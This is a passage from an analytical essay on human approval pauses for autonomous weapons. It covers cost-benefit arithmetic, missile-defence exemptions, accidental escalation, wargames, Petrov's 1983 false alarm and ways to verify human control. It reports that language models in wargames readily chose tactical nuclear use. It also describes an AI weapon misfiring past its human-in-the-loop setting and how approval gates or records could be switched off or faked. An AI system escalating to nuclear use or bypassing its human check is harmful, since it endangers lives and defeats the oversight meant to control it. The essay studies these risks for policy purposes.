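Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, of which 10 are wrong (p = 0.1), and each wrong attack does ten times as much harm as a valid one does good (H = 10V). Suppose reviewers also refuse 5 percent of valid attacks (f = 0.05), and delay loses 10 percent of the valid attacks they approve (d = 0.1). These numbers are illustrative and not drawn from any real weapon.

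If the review catches 20 percent of errors, it stops two wrong attacks and avoids harm worth 20V. Reviewers also refuse 4.5 of the 90 valid attacks, and delay loses another 8.55, for a total loss of about 13V, so the pause is worthwhile. If the review catches only 5 percent of errors, it avoids harm worth 5V for the same loss, and the pause does more harm than good. The break-even catch rate is about 13 percent.

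The table gives both results per proposed attack, first under the initial assumptions and then with one or two of them changed at a time. H stays at 10V and f at 0.05 throughout.

| Case | Harm prevented | Value lost | Does the pause pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, c = 0.2, d = 0.1 | 0.20V | 0.13V | Yes |
| Weak review: c = 0.05 | 0.05V | 0.13V | No |
| Weak review, but the target can wait: c = 0.05, d = 0 | 0.05V | 0.045V | Yes, narrowly |
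| More accurate software: p = 0.01, c = 0.2 | 0.02V | 0.14V | No |
| Any delay loses the engagement: c = 0.2, d = 1 | 0.20V | 0.90V | No |

The third case fits a strike on a fixed building. Even a poor review can be worthwhile if waiting loses nothing, so an army can't cite speed as a reason to skip one there. The fourth case weakens the argument for checkpoints. As software improves, each review prevents less harm but still spoils valid attacks, so it is worthwhile only if an error would do very great harm. With one target in a hundred wrong, H would have to be about 72 times V to justify the pause.

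In the first case, the pause helps, but the attacks still do more harm than they achieve in military value. Without a review, the 100 attacks achieve 90V of military value and do 100V of harm. With the review, they achieve about 77V and do 80V of harm. It would be better to stop using the software until it makes fewer mistakes. The test only compares pausing with not pausing, so someone still has to ask whether the attack should happen at all.

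The formula simplifies by assuming that delay does not affect the wrong attacks. Delay sometimes helps by itself, as it probably would have with the British Tornado. It can also make things worse, as when a bus pulls up beside a radar.

The inputs are hard to estimate. The experiments on automation bias do not give a value for c at a working checkpoint, and c and f tend to rise together because a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also refuses more valid targets. H and V are even harder to estimate because civilian lives and military gain have no common unit. Writing H = 10V does not provide one, but it lets others see and challenge the commander's assumption.

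A commander must also carry out any feasible check the law requires, even when the test shows that the expected military loss is greater. The formula gives no weight to having a person who answers for the decision, or to Wallach's claim that a machine should not make it. Someone who agrees with Wallach could accept every number in the table and still insist on human approval.

### Why defensive weapons get exemptions

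The test explains why even many critics of autonomous weapons accept an exception for missile defence. A delay loses the engagement, so d is close to 1. V is large because the lives of a ship's crew or a town's residents are at stake. If the target really is an unmanned missile, H is small because a mistaken shot usually wastes only ammunition.

*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, describes the same features in older systems, which were mostly defensive, often stayed in one place with their operators nearby, and attacked a limited set of targets. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the peace group PAX, notes that guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer systems. SIPRI found that at least 89 countries had automatic air-defence systems, so a treaty that banned them would have little chance.

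The argument for an exemption weakens if any of those features changes. When the approaching object is an airliner, as it was for the *Vincennes*, H is hundreds of lives, even if the crew believes it is defending itself.

### Cheaper ways to check

Armies can do much of the checking before an attack, when a delay does less harm and planners can spend hours on a question that an operator would have to answer in seconds. Air-defence crews already do this when they load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into their systems and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Crews setting up the land-based Phalanx map the areas where the gun may not shoot. Once a battle begins, these limits add no delay, and they still work if 30 targets arrive together.

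Limits set in advance catch only the errors planners foresaw. An aircraft that leaves its planned route may fly into a zone marked as safe for firing. A short operating period reduces this risk because less can change in that time. Even Horowitz acknowledges that a munition able to loiter for days and travel around the world would raise other questions. For a radar-hunting munition, commanders could authorise a 20-minute search and require a new decision before extending it.

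A loitering munition can circle while it waits for an operator's decision. A five-minute wait would use about 6 percent of the Mini Harpy's minimum endurance. If jamming blocks the link near the radar, the munition could turn back to a place where the link works and send its pictures from there. Waiting is still risky, because the radar crew may switch the radar off and leave, or someone may shoot the munition down. But the operator can weigh that risk for each target instead of assuming that every strike is urgent.

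These options can also be combined. Planners could approve a list of known radars before launch, let the munition attack those for the next ten minutes without further approval, and require it to circle and request approval for any radar not on the list. Operators would then spend their time on the targets that nobody has examined. If a school is near one of the listed radars, planners could require a fresh check there too.

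### How exemptions widen

An exemption written for missiles can spread to other targets without anyone deciding to abandon human control. Phalanx began as a shipboard defence against missiles and aircraft. Later models also fire at helicopters, drones and small boats, and the army has used it at bases on land, including Baghdad's Green Zone. The operator stations for identifying boats and helicopters show that designers recognised the problem. A rule that exempts "Phalanx" by name would still cover all these uses, but Wallach's exception would not, because he defines it by use.

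Patriot's automatic mode spread in a similar way. Its engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many friendly and civilian aircraft, and its first crews were told not to use the automatic mode. In 1991, crews needed it against Iraq's Scud missiles. The army's confidence in the mode then grew faster than its understanding of it, according to Hawley, who warned about the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper. By 2003, crews were using a mode justified by the threat of ballistic missiles in airspace full of allied jets.

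Hawley adds that American air defences had long been required to keep "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Bode (2021) argues in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a summary of her report with Watts, that decades of automated air defence have gradually reduced the human role in specific decisions to use force. On that view, the exemption changes what armies regard as normal control, even for weapons it was never meant to cover.

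Pressure to widen the exemptions continues. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, said that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", The Cipher Brief reported. One of his examples was a planned space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys. The time limit in this missile-defence example is real, but he also cited autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz, where a vessel can usually stop and wait. If a single policy covers both, the interceptor's time limit may be used to excuse the lack of a human check on much slower systems.

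ARI says that physics, not doctrine, determines the time available to respond to incoming projectiles. This is true of a rocket fired at close range, but for slower threats the time also depends on where an army places its radars and how many reviewers it employs. A stricter exemption could therefore require an army to show that, even with reasonable sensors and staffing, the threat leaves too little time for a useful review, and that a mistaken shot is unlikely to kill anyone. The army would have to show this again for each new kind of target, and a faster system would not qualify merely because its designers had left out the operator.

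## Can pauses prevent accidental escalation, and would opponents keep to them?

When an army considers the drawbacks of a pause, it usually thinks about its own attack. But when both sides have automated weapons, the weapons can also react to each other and start a fight that neither government ordered. A pause might prevent that, but an army that pauses takes a risk if its opponent does not.

### How two automated forces could start a fight

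Suppose countries A and B keep forces close together in a disputed strait. Neither wants a war, but each has set its weapons to respond automatically to certain threats.

1. Jamming sends one of A's unarmed surveillance drones off course towards B's coast.
2. B's coastal battery detects the drone and switches on the radar that guides its missiles.
3. One of A's radar-hunting munitions, there to protect A's ships, picks up the radar and dives on it.
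4. B's software traces the munition to the ship that launched it and fires an anti-ship missile.
5. A's ship shoots down the missile, and A's other weapons attack the launcher.

All this could happen within a few minutes. Each response might seem reasonable self-defence to the people who programmed it, but together they turn a navigation error into an exchange of missiles. When commanders look at their screens, each sees evidence that the other side attacked. Strategists call B's use of its radar inadvertent escalation, because B acted deliberately but did not expect the result.

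Wallach's warning about unpredictable systems applies especially here, since A's engineers cannot test their weapons against B's secret software. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that interactions between opposing systems could cause an accidental war before people can intervene. He describes a simulated attack on a ship that the US Air Force presented at the 2019 Dubai Airshow. A satellite found the ship, machines passed the data along, and the only human decision left was whether a destroyer should fire its missile. Without that decision, a satellite error could lead directly to a launch.

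A five-second delay before each of the three attacks in steps 3 to 5 would add only 15 seconds and might change nothing. An approval gate could stop the exchange at any of those steps, but only if the reviewer had a reason to refuse. At step 4, B's officer would need to suspect that A's attack was a mistake.

### The flash crash and trading halts

Writers on autonomous weapons often compare accidental escalation to the "flash crash" of May 2010. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 9 percent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour, according to Keating's Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). People blamed trading programs that had reacted to one another without human intervention. Scharre uses the crash in *Army of None* to warn of a "flash war".

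The comparison explains well how the trouble starts, since rules that are sensible individually can do damage together. It gives less support to pauses as a remedy. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. ARI happens to propose the same delay for weapons. But the exchange stopped every trader at once, so no one risked losing out to a rival who kept trading.

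No authority can halt both sides in a conflict the way a stock exchange can halt trading. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it cannot switch off either side's missiles, and if one side stops alone, the other may keep firing. Stock exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades after the crash, but nobody can undo a strike that has killed people.

The nearest military equivalent is an advance agreement between the two sides, with a way for them to talk. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In the strait, A could use a hotline to tell B that A's drone had drifted. The call would take minutes, so B would have to hold its missiles for that long.

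### What wargames have found

RAND, an American research organisation, explored the problem in a wargame published in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that all sides had AI and autonomous systems.

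In the wargame run by Wong's team, players changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. In one case, according to the passage Sauer quotes, systems on "full auto" used force in a situation nobody had anticipated, although the players did not intend to use any. The team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring, but Wong said "it was a different game" once people died.

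The players in RAND's game had given up human control on purpose, as a threat. Cold War strategists compared this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. Keating describes how Horowitz applied the idea to the Cuban crisis. If President Kennedy could have convinced the Soviets that his weapons would automatically fire on any ship that ran his blockade, they might have been more likely to turn back. But a mistake by those weapons could have started the war he was trying to avoid. A mandatory approval gate would take this threat away from leaders. Losing it would make it harder for a government to look committed, but could also have prevented the accident in RAND's game.

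RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. It calls the work exploratory and recommends more games. One game can show that a chain of events is possible and why players set it off, but not how likely it is in a real crisis. War on the Rocks says a game played only once or twice is valuable partly for how its players reach their decisions.

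A larger game gives some reason to doubt that commanders will adjust human control to a weapon's reliability. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts in 48 teams advise a US president during a crisis near Taiwan. Each team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a significant effect on the teams' choices.

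In the next move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire caused casualties among China's maritime militia. The misfire was scripted, so the game could not test whether a pause would have prevented it. Lamparth and colleagues also ran the game with three language models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, but these models are too old to be good evidence about current ones.

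Keating played a later game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. His team, acting as senior Chinese commanders, had an AI system that could coordinate a whole fleet's defences and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. The team required a human order before the system fired. Every group in the game made the same choice and kept to it however dangerous the crisis became.

In Keating's account, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops, and the two countries came close to war. A "human in the loop" setting does not help if a fault can bypass it. An approval gate would be more secure if it physically blocked the firing circuit. After the misfire, the crisis escalated at human speed as politicians called for retaliation and navies began joint patrols, and no pause in a weapon's software could have stopped that.

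Caution can also be dangerous. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team of people and an AI system each played the US National Security Council in a simulated Taiwan crisis. China invaded when the AI played, which acted more cautiously, but backed down against the human team, which acted more aggressively early on. The human team had also refused to authorise force to defend two outlying island groups, but it showed resolve by escorting ships through China's blockade and warning that it considered an attack on a US satellite an act of war. This is one scenario, but it suggests that a government can hold fire without looking weak.

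Keating reports that when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini played against each other in a King's College London study, published in February 2026, they were very likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which builds on that work, cautions that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. The results are a reason to keep chatbots away from launch decisions, but the study did not test a human checkpoint.

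### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known evidence for human delay comes from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported one American nuclear missile launch and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sauer places the event during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders, but that exercise took place in November.

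Petrov later said that he had followed a gut feeling. He had wondered why an American attack would involve only a few missiles, and he knew from experience that the warning system was not fully trustworthy. Sauer argues that a completely automated system could not have made this decision. Engineers could have programmed one to distrust a report of so few missiles, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

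The case shows that a person with a few minutes can use knowledge the sensors do not supply, but not how often people do so. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo while under attack from American depth charges and unable to reach Moscow. The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data and still shot down an airliner.

Petrov may not have prevented a war, because his superiors might have concluded without him that the alarm was false. He also doubted the alarm partly because he knew the system was unreliable. A rule can give another officer time and a second source to consult, but it can't ensure that the officer will be sceptical.

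### The US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

According to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. This is the clearest human decision point that the United States and China have both accepted. It specifies the weapon and the decision, which the CCW talks have not managed to do for conventional arms.

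AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the US defence act for fiscal 2025 also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and that the Senate committee's latest bill would forbid automated launches.

The promise was relatively easy to make because neither government gave up a capability it was eager to have. Sauer found almost nobody who wanted to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. With conventional weapons, however, armies want the speed that a pause would take away.

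The statement also doesn't cover Petrov's job. He was assessing a warning and had no power to launch anything, so a country could replace him with software and still keep its promise, as long as a person made the final decision. That person might then have only a few minutes to decide, and no officer to say that the warning looked wrong.

Automated conventional weapons can raise nuclear risks too. Sauer discusses Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American vessel designed to follow submarines. Experts dispute how well such vessels could find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, but a government that feared losing its missiles might feel pressure to use them early.

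### Would the other side pause too?

Each government must decide whether to accept a pause without being sure what its opponent will do. The table gives invented values for the four possible outcomes, with government A's value first and government B's second. Higher values are better.

| | B pauses | B does not pause |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4: people have time to stop a mistaken exchange | 0, 3: B can fire first |
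| **A does not pause** | 3, 0: A can fire first | 2, 2: both are fast, and so are their mistakes |

With these values, A does best to pause if B pauses (4 is better than 3) and not to pause if B doesn't (2 is better than 0). The same is true for B. This is a problem of trust, which game theorists call a stag hunt or assurance game. If q is the probability that B will pause, A should pause when

4q > 3q + 2(1 − q)

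which means that q must be greater than two-thirds. Anything that makes each side more confident in the other, such as inspections or a record of restraint, could be enough.

Now suppose that firing first against an opponent who pauses is worth 5 instead of 3. Each side then does better by not pausing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it because each side would cheat even if it trusted the other to pause. Cheating gains one point, so the expected penalty must be more than one point to deter it. If inspectors would catch half of all violations, the penalty for being caught must be more than two points.

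Sauer thinks the long-term risks to the great powers themselves outweigh the military gains, which implies that they would keep to a pause if they trusted their opponents to do the same. But he also says that attacking at machine speed is probably the main reason armies want autonomy, which suggests that the temptation to cheat is strong. That temptation probably varies by weapon. A state gains little if its opponent spends ten minutes reviewing a strike on a bridge, but a great deal if the opponent's drones pause in the middle of a battle between swarms. States are therefore more likely to keep to a pause that covers only attacks that can wait.

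An exemption for missile defence also helps, because a country that pauses its attacks can still protect itself. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for the robot arms control committee that Sharkey chaired, proposes a condition. Where a person has time to react, even an exempt system should hold fire until safety requires an automatic response. But a defender who waits until the last moment may have no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

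### Checking a few lines of software

Inspectors can count missiles, but as Sauer notes, nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. Gubrud and Altmann warn that if a drone can already find, track and rank targets, and waits only for a "go" signal, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. A minimum delay might be a single number in the program, which a government could set to zero in a war after passing an inspection. Even if a government let rivals read its code, it could load a different version after they left.

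Gubrud and Altmann expect that states would struggle to hide the large-scale tests that powerful autonomous weapons need. This helps less with a pause, because an army could openly test a weapon with its approval gate switched on and remove the gate later. They therefore propose checking individual attacks afterwards:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
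2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, converts the part of the record around the attack command into a hash. This is a string of characters that will no longer match if anyone changes even one bit of the record. The box also stores the time of the command.
3. The state keeps the record. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the hashes and times, which reveal nothing about tactics.
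4. Another glass box on the weapon records when it fired and stores the hash it receives from the console. The command must have come before the shot.
5. If there is good reason to suspect an autonomous attack, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

The record is meant to show that a person gave the order. If it went back far enough, it could also show how long the operator had looked at the target before approving it, information that a rule on minimum delays would need.

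The hash proves that nobody altered the record later, but not that the record was accurate in the first place. An army could have an actor sit at a console while software chose the targets. An operator who approved every target without thinking would also leave a valid record. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and they describe the scheme as a conceptual sketch.

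The box on the weapon works best when the weapon returns. A loitering munition would destroy its box along with the target, leaving only the half of the evidence stored in the console. Jamming could stop the hash from reaching the weapon, so an honest army might be unable to prove its case. Every remotely operated weapon would also need to be on a register, which is hard to imagine for cheap drones that armies use by the thousand. A cheating state could leave some weapons off the register.

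Records also arrive too late to stop a fight. They could deter some violations and help settle who broke the rules, but only if the accused state hands them over. The Pentagon has not yet published its own findings on the Minab school, and a government at war would have more reason to delay.

Altmann still defended the idea in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), arguing that secure records can help prove human control. Gubrud and Altmann claim in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records, inspections and national intelligence together would keep any state from risking a violation for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits look less hypothetical now that Russia and Ukraine use automation to get drones past jamming.

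States do make agreements they can't verify. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers without any compliance measures. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, as Sauer observes, and they expect far more from autonomy. These precedents are therefore much less encouraging where cheating could win a battle than where the problem is trust.

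### Pausing alone

A country may want a pause even if it expects nobody to copy it. In the table, A would pause alone if that were worth more than the 2 it gets when neither side pauses. Avoiding friendly fire could be worth that much. To protect its own pilots, the United States required its Patriot crews in 2003 to get permission for each engagement, and it did not need a promise from Iraq to do so.

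Commanders also want to keep control of their forces. The teams in the Hoover game kept a person in the loop without any treaty, and a general who cannot predict what the fleet will do next has trouble planning. Software errors make its behavior harder to predict. Sauer cites an industry rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code at best, which would mean 500 to 2,500 errors in a program of five million lines. Enemies can also feed a weapon false navigation signals or alter what its sensors detect, and a human check gives an army some protection against being tricked into an attack.

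An approval gate on one side can be enough to stop a chain of automatic responses. If B had required approval before step 4 in the strait, A's munition would still have hit the radar, but B's missile would have stayed in its launcher while an officer tried to find out what had happened. Nothing would then have triggered A's weapons to attack the launcher. B would have lost a radar, and perhaps its crew, but avoided a larger fight.

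If A's attack was deliberate, however, B could lose the launcher as well while it waits. B can reduce that risk by moving its launchers around, hiding them or keeping some well back from the coast. A force that can survive the first attack has time to spend ten minutes on the telephone before it responds.
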